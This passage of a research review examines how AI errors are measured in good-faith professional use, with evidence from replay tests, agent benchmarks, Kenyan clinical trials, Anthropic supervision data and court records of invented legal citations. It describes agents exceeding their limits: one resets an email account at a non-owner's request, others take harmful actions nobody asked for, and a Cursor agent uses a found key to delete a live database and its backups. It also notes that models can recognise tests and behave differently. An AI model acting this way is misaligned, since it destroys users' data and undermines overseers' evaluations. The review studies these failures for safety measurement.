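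Replays also make it harder for a model to recognise a test and behave differently. GPT-5.2 identified 99 to 100 per cent of runs from conventional tests as tests. It gave that label to about 5 per cent of replayed conversations and about 5 per cent of genuine ones.

The method currently has two large gaps in covering competent professional use. The main study excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so it missed much of the work that professionals do. The 20 categories cover forbidden content and misaligned actions, such as deceiving the user about a tool, so a wrong drug dose or a misread contract counts only if it fits one of them. OpenAI could use the method to count ordinary errors, but the grader would have to know the right answer, which is often hard to determine.

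OpenAI also looks for problems that its categories miss by having models search past conversations for places where the user's mood got worse and check whether ChatGPT caused it. This should find errors that annoy people, but a user who believes a plausible wrong answer has no reason to be annoyed.

Replaying an agent's work is harder, because the agent acts on files and websites that have changed since. Williams and colleagues had a model imitate the tools, as in ToolEmu, but also gave it the original record, a copy of the code from that time and other aids. Another model was shown a genuine run and an imitated one and asked which was genuine. It chose the imitation 49.5 per cent of the time, about what guessing would produce. When the imitating model did not have those aids, the figure was 11.6 per cent.

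These tests will probably miss very rare disasters, since a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a one in ten chance of appearing in a sample of a million. OpenAI also acknowledges that outside researchers generally can't see private conversations. They can replay WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, but forecasts from it were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

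### How these designs compare with attack testing

For comparison, *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents respond to attacks. The team built working copies of more than 50 services, including Gmail and PayPal, and a program that searches for attacks on agents using those services. The resulting benchmark has 6,682 tasks, 3,876 of them attacks. Between about a quarter and 60 per cent of the attacks succeeded, depending on the agent and the kind of attack.

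| Design | Realism | Coverage | Judging | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack testing (DTap) | Close copies of real services, with attacks that a search has improved | Harms that laws and company policies forbid | Software checks whether the attacker's goal came about | 16,000 expert hours and $120,000 of model use |
| Searching for wordings (AutoElicit) | Believable requests, but unusually unlucky ones | Rare failures that a model can imagine | Models, with human checks on samples | A few hundred dollars for the starting variants, plus up to ten runs of each |
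| Hand-built tasks (OS-BLIND, OSGuard, Singapore and South Korea) | Ordinary requests in surroundings chosen for their risks | Hazards that the designers thought of | Software, or models with written criteria | More than 1,000 hours for OS-BLIND |
| Studies over several turns | High with real users, lower with simulated ones | Effects that build up slowly | Measurements of people | High with real users |
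| Profiles of particular users | Realistic questions, imaginary people | Advice that suits some users and harms others | Models, so far without formal validation | Professionals have to write the profiles |
| Replayed conversations | Real requests | Common failures of the kinds that graders look for | Models | Little manual work, but the best data are private |

Replacing the attacker in a test with an honest user changes how the result is judged more than it changes any other part of the test. An attacker has a definite goal, such as moving money to a certain account, and software can check whether the money moved. With an honest user, the tester has to know what the person would have objected to, which nobody has written down.

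Models used as judges can flag too many runs, as AutoElicit's did, or too few, as GPT-4.1 did in OpenAgentSafety. In a sample of GPT-4o's runs from OpenAgentSafety, human experts labelled 72 per cent unsafe and GPT-4.1 only 36 per cent. GPT-4.1 often missed cases where the agent carried out an unsafe request without agreeing to it in words. In the Singapore and South Korean tests, the judge matched human judgements on 96 to 99 per cent of the criteria in a sample, because the criteria were narrow, such as whether an email contained a particular password. But somebody has to foresee a harm before writing a narrow criterion for it, so the tests with the most reliable judging are also the least able to reveal new harms.

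Honest-user tests don't take much less time to build. Chen and colleagues report 16,000 hours of work, or about 2.4 hours per task, including the time spent building copies of the services. OS-BLIND took more than three hours per task.

### The same systems with and without an attacker

A few studies have tested the same agents with both harmless and openly malicious instructions. OS-BLIND rewrote its harmless instructions as openly malicious ones and left the rest of the task unchanged. Harm fell substantially because well-trained models recognised the malicious requests and refused them. When Claude models refused, they nearly always did so at the first step, and they rarely reconsidered once they had started work. Training a model to refuse malicious requests gives little protection when the request is benign and the harm arises later in the task.

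OpenAgentSafety includes tasks with honest users, with malicious users, and with honest users who have a malicious colleague or customer. Claude Sonnet 3.7 behaved unsafely in 85.7 per cent of the tasks with honest users but 30 per cent of those with malicious ones. However, o3-mini behaved unsafely in 80.7 per cent of the tasks with malicious users. Vijayvargiya and colleagues used different tasks for each kind of user, so some of the difference may come from the tasks. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4 already did much better with honest users than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

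Attacks the user doesn't know about have the opposite effect. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) ran web agents on the same 60 cases with and without instructions planted by an attacker. Both failure measures were higher under attack for every combination of agent and model, one of them by 16 to 27 percentage points. Unlike the tasks in OS-BLIND, the harmless versions of these cases contained no trap, which helps explain why agents did better on them.

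An agent can tell from an openly malicious request that harm is intended, but not from a planted instruction. A low score on a test of misuse is therefore no evidence that an agent is safe for honest users, and a high score on a test of prompt injection probably overstates how often it will fail them. Nearly half of DTap's tasks involve no attack, so it could have supplied a much larger comparison. But Chen and colleagues used those tasks only to measure whether agents could do the work, and did not record whether the agents caused damage in the process.

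## Evidence from systems in daily use

Researchers who test agents pick tasks in which something could go wrong. Studies of daily use cover whatever work arrives, without planting errors or searching for wordings that cause them, so they should give a better idea of how often good-faith use does harm. But real work has no answer key, so someone has to find the errors before anyone can count them.

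### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from Penda Health, a company that runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised internship but is not a physician. Researchers have published three studies of AI Consult, a tool built on GPT-4o that comments on the officer's notes.

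*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied a version that ran in the background and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Officers had to acknowledge a red alert before continuing. Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics, and the study covered nearly 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 outside physicians rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing who had used the tool or what the study was about.

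Clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply these rates:

| Share of visits with an error | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | about 35% | about 29% |
| Treatment | about 57% | about 49% |

The rates are high partly because the physicians judged the written record, where a missing follow-up plan can count as a treatment error. When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only modestly better than chance. Any single rating is therefore doubtful, but the comparison between the groups is more reliable because the raters could not favour either group.

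The tool missed many of the errors that the physicians found. When its last signal on treatment was green, the physicians still found a treatment error in 34 per cent of visits. In some of these visits, the tool ran silently and the clinician did not see its signals. An officer who took green to mean that the treatment was right would often have been mistaken, at least by the physicians' standard.

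Korom and colleagues relied on Penda's safety reports, which any employee can file, to look for harm. Employees filed 12 reports in ten weeks, seven of them about patients whose clinicians had the tool. Reviewers found no case in which its advice had created a new danger. In three cases it had failed to suggest something safer, including one in which a woman in early pregnancy received a drug she should not have had. Two patients died, and the tool had raised red alerts about both. One was in the group whose clinicians could not see the alerts. The other was an infant treated early in the rollout, when alerts did not appear reliably.

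At first, clinicians with the tool left nearly as many red alerts unresolved as clinicians who never saw them. Penda then began coaching clinicians and showed each one how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their colleagues'. The share of visits with an unresolved alert fell from 35–40 per cent to 20 per cent, and the tool's benefits grew. But this measure improves whenever clinicians agree with the tool, whether or not the tool is right, so the same coaching with a less accurate tool could teach automation bias.

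OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study, chose the physicians and took part in the analysis.

### A randomised trial that followed the patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a trial funded by the Gates Foundation that measured what happened to patients instead of what clinicians wrote. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

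Research assistants phoned the patients on days 3 and 14, and two physicians independently reviewed each reported event. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which officers had the tool.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 per cent) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0 per cent) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. Failure was more common with the tool in the raw results and less common in the adjusted ones, probably because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the group with the tool and 401 in the other. The trial does not establish whether the tool helped patients, though a large effect in either direction is unlikely.

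Six patients died and 27 went into hospital during the trial, and reviewers linked none of these events to the tool. However, Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. When a study finds no cases of a harm among *n* patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. For 4,693 patients, that is roughly 1 in 1,600. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so the result is compatible with up to about 250 serious harms a year, assuming reviewers would have recognised every harm the tool caused. Detecting a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions would have taken more than 100,000 patients.

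An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts and judged 42 of them at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20 per cent of cases and partly in another 57 per cent. The review did not cover green signals, so it could not find cases in which the tool had overlooked a problem.

### Harmful advice in ordinary consultations

Much the same team had already audited AI Consult's first version, which clinicians opened by pressing a button. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) covers a random sample of 1,469 consultations from July to September 2024 in which clinicians had asked the tool for its fullest advice. Kenyan physicians compared the clinician's first notes, the tool's advice and the final notes.

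They found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 consultations (7.8 per cent), and rated 37 of them as major concerns. In 67 of the 115, some or all of the harmful advice appeared in the final notes. In the formula for errors that get through, *p* was 7.8 per cent, clinicians caught 42 per cent of the errors, and 4.6 per cent of consultations ended with harmful advice in the record. The tool also led clinicians to remove or reduce a danger in their own first notes in 118 consultations. That is fewer than two corrections for each harmful recommendation in the notes. The CORA experiment found more than six corrections for each right answer lost, though the two studies counted differently.

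Clinicians seemed to follow 58 per cent of harmful advice but only 22 per cent of beneficial advice, an asymmetry that Agweyu and colleagues say needs explaining. Their counting method may explain part of it. When they reviewed the major concerns, they found that most were failures to object, for example when the tool endorsed a bad treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician who then changed nothing counted as following harmful advice, while following good advice usually meant changing the plan, which busy people tend not to do. The tool's approval still did some damage if it removed the last chance to reconsider.

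Harmful advice involved an unsuitable medicine (54 cases) or left out an important possible diagnosis (37 cases) more often than it contained an obvious error. Both problems look like ordinary medical opinions. Physicians found invented or clinically inaccurate content in 50 consultations. In one, the tool expanded "FGC", which meant "fair general condition", to "female genital circumcision", a mistake a clinician would spot at once. It also treated an oxygen reading of 95 per cent as abnormal, although that is unremarkable at Nairobi's altitude.

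Follow-up reviews found no patients injured by the harmful advice. But the physicians who did the audit could see the advice, and there was no comparison group. Opinions also varied, and one reviewer raised ten of the 37 major concerns.

In an earlier review, Penda's own quality team examined 100 random cases from the first version and found no unsafe advice, according to Korom and colleagues. If 7.8 per cent of the advice was harmful, a sample of 100 would contain no harmful advice only about three times in 10,000, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference. Either the tool and its use had changed a lot within months, or the two sets of reviewers had different ideas of harm.

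### How people supervise agents

AI companies' logs cover far more work than a chain of clinics does, but they mostly record what people did and seldom whether the result was right. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses records from Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that its customers built. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending an email.

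Claude Code's default at the time was to ask the user to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions let everything run without approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn is the stretch of work between the agent's starting and its next stop.)

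Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they move from approving every step to watching the agent and interrupting when needed. The data fit this, since someone who approves each step can refuse a bad one without interrupting. However, people who reach 750 sessions liked the agent enough to keep using it, and they may give it longer jobs, which leave more time to interrupt. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32 per cent supplied a correction or missing technical context. If that share also held for experienced users, they corrected the agent or gave it missing technical context in about 3 per cent of turns.

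People supervised the customers' agents less on harder tasks. They were involved in some way in 87 per cent of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67 per cent on complex ones. Anthropic classed only 0.8 per cent of all the calls as irreversible. It used Claude to make these classifications, and privacy rules prevented its staff from checking them by hand against the underlying data.

When people do review each action, they nearly always approve it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of permission requests but rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposed before starting. The high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because a careful user would also approve 97 per cent of requests if 97 per cent of the commands were safe. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which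 people stop paying attention to what they approve, but a log of approvals doesn't show how long or how carefully anyone looked at each request.

Anthropic ran an experiment to separate them. It had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one request was swapped for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, similar to the decline Parasuraman's team saw in people monitoring engine gauges. The testers had no code of their own at risk, so programmers at work may do better. Anthropic also stood to benefit from a low figure, because it was about to replace the requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

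Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. The share was 2.4 per cent for those with the automatic check. A rate of 6.3 per cent would mean 63 in every million sessions if the systems flag one session in 1,000, or 630 if they flag one in 100. These figures leave out harmful sessions that were not flagged. Users also chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

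Exposure to such errors is growing. In a later analysis of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic found that Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

### Harm that builds up in conversation

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from a single week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leads someone to hold distorted beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand was a severe case. The most common severe risk was of distorted beliefs, which Anthropic puts at about 1 in 1,300 conversations, or over 1,100 in the sample.

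These figures describe a risk that a model detected in the text of conversations. They don't show how many people came to believe something false. They are also a poor guide to professional work, because the conversations came from consumer accounts.

Users who had apparently acted on bad advice about their values or behaviour rated those conversations below average, and some expressed regret. But users who had adopted false beliefs and apparently acted on them still rated their conversations well, The Decoder reports. A company that searched its logs for unhappy users would therefore miss this second group.

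### Agents in a live laboratory

Smaller studies can document a failure in full, which logs rarely do. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave six agents their own email accounts, storage and control of a computer, then let 20 AI researchers interact with them for two weeks in February 2026. The researchers spent most of the study trying to break the agents, but some problems arose without any hostile behavior.

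One agent was told to check its email and respond when appropriate. It kept answering messages it had already answered, because nobody had told it when to stop. The researchers first asked it to find its own way of keeping track, and eventually limited it to unread messages. Getting the instruction right took several days of revisions. The repeated replies were easy to notice, but the fix could cause a fault that is harder to notice, because the agent will skip any message that the owner opens and leaves for it.

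In a less clear case, a researcher who was not the agent's owner asked it to keep a secret, and later to delete the email that contained it. The agent had no tool for deleting emails. After she pressed it, it proposed resetting the whole account, asked her rather than its owner to confirm, and went ahead when she did. It lost access to its mail as a result, without any reliable check that the secret was gone. Shapira and colleagues do not label her an adversary, but she was testing the agent and had no authority over the account. An honest colleague who wanted an embarrassing message removed could have made the same request.

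Neither case is evidence of how often such failures happen. Shapira and colleagues set out to show that failures were possible and did not estimate rates. They also gave the agents unusually broad powers and ignored the security advice that came with the software.

### What people report about their own use

Surveys are a cheap way to ask people whether they check AI output, but people can report only the errors they noticed. Korom and colleagues surveyed clinicians at the end of their study, and 36 of the 57 who had AI Consult replied. All 36 thought it had improved the quality of their care, and 75 per cent called the improvement substantial. One clinician commented that the tool "improves quality but also can mislead". The blinded physicians also found an improvement, but they found treatment errors in about half of the visits.

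The survey covered quality of care, satisfaction and whether clinicians would recommend the tool, so it can't show how often they checked its advice. More than a third of clinicians with the tool did not reply, and they may have liked it less than those who did. Clinicians may also hesitate to criticise a tool their employer is promoting, even in an anonymous survey.

Asking people whether they check AI output raises further problems. A lawyer who looks up each case and one who reads every cited page could both truthfully answer that they "always check", though only the second would find a misstated ruling. If 90 per cent of workers say they usually check, the share of outputs checked could still be lower, because the people who use AI most may check least. Memory is also unreliable, as the pilots' accounts of their own checks showed. Survey answers are more believable when researchers can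 compare them with a record of what the same people opened, changed or refused.

### What each rate is a share of

The studies count different things, so their percentages can't be ranked against one another.

| What researchers counted | Out of | Result | What the rate leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failures in the trial | Patients | 2.2% with the tool, 2.0% without | Which failures the tool caused or prevented |
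| Harmful advice in the final notes | Consultations with the tool | 4.6% | What the clinician would have written anyway |
| Interruptions of Claude Code | Turns | 5–9% | Errors that the user did not notice |
| Irreversible actions by agents | Tool calls | 0.8% | Whether the action was a mistake |
| Serious harm that users had not asked for | Flagged sessions | 2.4–6.3% | The rate in all sessions |
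| Severe risk of distorted beliefs | Conversations | 1 in 1,300 | Whether the user came to harm |

The same risk can look small when measured per tool call and large when measured per job. If 0.8 per cent of tool calls are irreversible, a job that takes 100 calls contains 0.8 irreversible actions on average. If such actions were scattered at random, 55 per cent of these jobs would include at least one. They probably cluster in jobs such as sending emails to customers, so that most jobs have none and a few have many. A manager deciding whether to let an agent work unsupervised needs the rate per job, and a regulator concerned with total harm also needs the number of jobs.

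### Errors that leave no trace

Logs can show corrections, complaints and refusals, but each of these requires somebody to notice a problem. If the system errs on a fraction *p* of tasks and users notice a fraction *v* of those errors, corrections appear in *p* × *v* of tasks. A fall in corrections from 4 to 2 per cent of tasks could mean that the system makes half as many errors, or that users notice half as large a share of them. Inside Anthropic, the average number of human interventions in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. The agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so better work probably explains much of the fall, but this could not be inferred from the number of interventions alone.

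Complaints can even be less common when care is worse. In the Penda study, patients who had received an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9 per cent) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3 per cent), perhaps because they were pleased to leave with a prescription. Clinicians gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to only 12.5 per cent of AI Consult's responses, and about 95 per cent of those ratings were positive.

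A blinded audit of a random sample avoids depending on what users notice. It could work like this:

1. The auditors draw finished tasks at random, including those that nobody complained about, and mix in similar work done without AI.
2. They remove anything that shows whether the person used AI or what it suggested.
3. Two qualified reviewers independently judge whether the work is right, and a third settles disagreements.
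4. Only then do the auditors open the logs, to see whether the system introduced each error, approved one that the user had made, or failed to flag it.

Blinding matters because a reviewer who sees the AI's advice may anchor on it, or may judge it more harshly because it came from a machine. Korom and colleagues largely followed the first two steps, but about three-quarters of the visits had only one physician reviewer, and no third reviewer settled disagreements about the rest. The 2024 audit by Agweyu and colleagues included the comparison in the fourth step, but its reviewers saw the AI's advice from the start.

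An example with invented numbers shows how an audit corrects the error count. Users complete 100,000 tasks and report problems in 1,000 of them, of which 900 prove to be real errors. Auditors sample 1,000 of the 99,000 tasks without a report and find errors in 30. That suggests 2,970 unreported errors, for a total of 3,870. By that estimate, users reported 23 per cent of the errors, and the error rate was 3.9 per cent rather than the 0.9 per cent calculated from their reports alone.

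The estimate is sensitive to reviewers' mistakes. If they wrongly mark 1 per cent of sound work as errors, about ten of the 30 errors are false alarms. The estimated total then falls to about 2,900, and the share that users caught rises to 31 per cent. If reviewers disagree as often as Korom's physicians did, an audit needs a second opinion on every error it finds and on a sample of the work it passes.

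Auditors need a different kind of sample to find rare disasters. An audit of 1,500 tasks can measure an error rate of 2 per cent to within about one percentage point, but it has only a 14 per cent chance of including any event that happens once in 10,000 tasks. Auditors can improve that chance by sampling more of the tasks where a mistake could do serious harm, such as prescriptions for infants or changes to a live database, and giving each of those tasks less weight when they calculate the overall rate. Clinics, law firms and software companies are better placed to do this than AI developers, because they hold the finished work and can find out later whether it was right.

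## Incident records: courts, software and public databases

Few organisations audit finished work at random, so most of what the public knows about AI errors comes from lists of things that went wrong. These lists record real losses, which experiments can't, and the better ones show how each loss happened. But they include only errors that somebody has noticed and made public, and hardly anyone counts the uses that went well.

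### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project, has collected more than 1,200 incidents of harm or near misses since November 2020. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, uses the database to identify six mechanisms by which AI systems come to cause harm. Hoffmann derived the mechanisms from more than 200 incidents and then tested them on a random sample of 200.

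| Mechanism | Intended? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Yes, by the developer | An app that makes fake nude pictures of real people |
| Misuse | Yes, by the user | Criminals get ChatGPT to write malicious software |
| Attack on the system | Yes, by an outsider | A flaw lets an attacker steer a car into oncoming traffic |
| AI failure | No | Faulty face recognition leads police to arrest the wrong person |
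| Failure of human oversight | No | A driver who is supposed to supervise the car reacts too late |
| Integration harm | No | Scheduling software works as planned but gives shop staff erratic hours |

AI failure contributed to 89 of the 200 sampled incidents (44.5 per cent), more than any other mechanism. As an estimate for the whole database, that percentage has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. An incident can involve several mechanisms, so the same case may also count as a failure of oversight.

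Not all of the 89 incidents involve competent people making honest mistakes. Hoffmann defines failure broadly enough to include biased search rankings, crashes of cars with driver assistance, and chatbots that threatened their users. In many of these incidents, nobody qualified was checking the output. Hoffmann's category for failures of human oversight is closer to the cooperative-user threat model, but it includes ordinary drivers as well as professionals. In some crashes, the car handed control back less than a second before impact, too late for even an expert to react.

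The database depends on journalists, and Hoffmann warns that it over-represents incidents that attract attention or fit a current public debate. Misuse of generative AI gets a lot of coverage, while integration harm is less newsworthy and probably under-represented. Some harm, such as the gradual effect on students' learning of over-reliance on AI, never takes the form of an incident. Failures' share of the database is therefore a poor estimate of their share of all harm from AI.

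The same caution applies to the attacks in the database, most of which took place in experiments and hurt nobody. Attackers may rarely succeed, or their victims may not report the attacks.

Hoffmann also concludes that harm has so far depended only weakly on a model's capability, because many incidents involved simple, single-purpose systems. But courts and benefits offices were using such systems long before chatbots existed. Nobody knows how often people used each kind of system, so we can't tell from the incidents which kind does more harm per use.

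### Charlotin's database of court decisions

Courts are a better source than newspapers because judges explain their decisions in writing. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on material an AI system made up, usually a citation. It leaves out mere allegations, with a few exceptions, and is not meant to track every fake citation or every use of AI in court.

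*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database held 2,334 cases by late November 2026. Most of the cases do not involve lawyers. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries in a copy downloaded on 12 October 2026, of which 885 concerned people representing themselves and 587 concerned lawyers. People without legal training who turn to ChatGPT because they cannot afford a lawyer may be entirely honest, but they are not qualified for the task, so only the lawyers' cases provide much evidence about competent users.

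Even some of the 587 don't belong. The database lists the AI tool only as "Implied" in 321 entries and as "Unidentified" in another 145. One entry, *Gittemeier v. Liberty Mutual*, concerns a filing with wrong case names, dates and courts. The insurer's lawyers reported the two worst errors a week after filing and blamed typing and poor eyesight. The judge found this explanation "simply not credible", but Charlotin notes that the court later accepted a technical audit that traced the errors, which looked just like an AI's, to a human source.

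Other lawyers tried to hide what they had done. A Colorado lawyer discovered the false citations before a hearing, said nothing, and then blamed an intern. *Attempts To Hide AI Use Show Bad Faith, Judge Says* (Mealey's, 2026) reports on a California lawyer who tried to conceal that AI had caused the errors in his briefing. These lawyers may have made the original mistake honestly, but because they misled a court about a filing, they are unreliable witnesses to how they prepared it. Such cases are best set aside.

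Nobody has published a count of the remaining honest cases. Vaquill found 116 entries involving American lawyers that were marked as leading to a professional sanction, but courts sanction lawyers for honest carelessness as well as for lying.

### A rise and an apparent fall

Vaquill's count includes four American lawyers' cases from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from roughly the first nine months of 2026. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) argues that better searching probably doesn't explain the increase, because it should also have turned up more cases from earlier years. That is reasonable, but it doesn't account for invented cases that judges failed to recognize at the time. If a judge in 2023 mistook an invented case for a bad reference and ignored it, the decision would contain nothing for Charlotin to find.

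The worldwide quarterly count now seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the decline to better models and tools.

Some of the fall is probably due to delay in finding cases. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. But the database held only 690 cases in mid-December 2025, according to eDiscovery Today. Courts can't have decided all of the other 254 in the last two weeks of that year, so Charlotin must have found many of them later. The counts for the latest quarters will probably grow in the same way.

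Better models could plausibly explain any remaining fall, though progress has not been steady. GPT-5.1 did worse than a 2024 model in the citation tests by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson. Lawyers may also have learned to look up each case after three years of news stories about colleagues who did not. That would make invented cases rarer in filings but might not reduce misstatements of real ones.

### Which lawyers appear in the database

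In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn examined 114 American cases from June 2023 to early October 2025 in which a lawyer's filing contained errors that AI had caused or was suspected of causing. The cases involved 129 firms and government offices, most of them small. Half were lawyers practising alone, and another 40 per cent were firms of two to 25 lawyers. Five lawyers appeared in more than one case, one of them in four cases within 30 days.

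Pfefferkorn suggests that overworked lawyers with little support turn to AI to save time and then lack the time to check its output. A large firm, by contrast, can have a junior lawyer read every citation. Pfefferkorn's explanation fits the laboratory finding that people check a machine less when they have other work to do.

However, the 90 per cent is a share of firms caught, so it doesn't measure how often small firms err. Small firms may file more of the documents in which courts find such errors, or use AI more. Large firms' opponents may also be more likely to settle a dispute before a judge writes about a citation. To show that small firms are more error-prone, someone would have to compare error rates in AI-assisted filings from small and large firms.

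Senior professionals also make these mistakes, sometimes without having decided to use AI. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a blog post quoting the Guardian, describes a senior crown prosecutor in England who cited a case that did not exist. The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI answer shown in an ordinary web search, which a policy on approved AI tools would probably not have covered.

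### From *Mata v. Avianca* to *Leiske v. Kidd*

The problem became famous in June 2023 with *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline. The passenger's two lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the airline's lawyers challenged the citations, the two stood by them and supplied supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge found bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. The case shows how such errors begin, but the lawyers' later conduct puts it outside good-faith use.

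*Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute in Delaware about who had to advance money for legal fees, is more informative because the lawyer was well prepared to use AI. Will (2026), in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, the judge's order of 1 July, sets out what happened:

1. On 22 January 2026, the plaintiffs' lawyer filed a brief after using a generative AI tool to revise the text.
2. On 27 January, the defendants' lawyers pointed out fictitious citations, made-up quotations and invented legal propositions.
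3. On 28 January, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted that he had not verified the citations, and attributed this to an oversight in a paralegal's review. He filed a corrected brief that removed the quotation marks around the false statements but kept the statements. The defendants' lawyers objected again.
4. On 29 January, he complained that they should have spoken to him first, and insisted that the authorities were real and supported his arguments.
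5. On 2 February, the judge ruled in favour of his clients on the fee dispute but kept the question of the errors open.

The corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil*, a real decision, for the idea that people who manage a company nearly always have a financial stake aligned with it. The decision does not contain that idea and concerns someone's use of company money for personal benefit. The correction failed because it removed the quotation marks but kept the false claim about the case. Looking up the name would not have revealed the error, since the case exists.

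*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. The firm required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 of its employees had completed AI ethics training. He gave the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then filed the brief without checking their work. On 13 November, the judge ordered him to pay $2,500 personally but did not penalize the firm because of its safeguards. She did not send him on an AI ethics course because he had already taken several and helped run the firm's own.

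This resembles the trial in Pakistan, where physicians trained in AI still did worse when its recommendations contained errors. Even people who know that a system makes things up need time to read the cases.

It is harder to say whether the lawyer acted in good faith throughout. The original filing looks like an honest failure, because he had arranged a check and relied on it too much. Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*, which summarises press coverage of the penalty, reports that the court found a lack of care. But in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case, the lawyers deleted fake cases and kept the statements of law they were supposed to support. Vaquill reports that the judge called this a cover-up. The *Leiske* brief is good evidence about competent, honest use up to 27 January, but is more doubtful as evidence after that date.

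### Who notices a false citation

In *Leiske*, the opposing lawyers found the errors within five days, while preparing a reply. In other cases, nobody on the other side could catch such errors. In *Cojom v. Roblen*, a 2025 Connecticut case, for example, the opponent had no lawyer. The judge noted that this left no adversary able to point out the three invented cases. The court had to investigate them itself.

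Judges sometimes find errors before the other side does. In a January 2026 order, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026) described a motion with eight faulty citations, including misquotations and decisions that did not support the claims. The court had begun drafting a demand for an explanation, then waited to see whether the opposing lawyers would find the problems too. A Delaware federal court discovered invented authorities in a 2025 brief and imposed penalties in November 2026. One of the three lawyers responsible had received the filing at the last minute, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, and so had little time to catch the errors.

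Lawyers also report their own errors. An opinion by Choe-Groves, a federal judge, describes a patent case in which the plaintiff's lawyer disclosed that his use of generative AI had introduced several errors into a brief already filed with the court. He still had to explain why he should not be punished. Courts have often said that prompt honesty leads to lighter penalties, which encourages lawyers to come forward, though they have less reason to if they expect nobody to notice.

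### Agents that deleted real data

An agent's mistake can do damage before anyone can review it. In April 2026, a programming agent running in Cursor, a tool for writing software, was doing routine work for a startup called PocketOS. It used one of Anthropic's Claude Opus models. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, reports that the agent found an access key in the company's code, used it to reach the live database the business depended on, and deleted the database and its backups. This took nine seconds, and the agent wrote an apology afterwards.

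PocketOS had asked for routine work, and no attacker was involved. A mistake about what the task required led to the loss of a database because the access key allowed the deletion. The backups were deleted too, which removed the usual way to recover.

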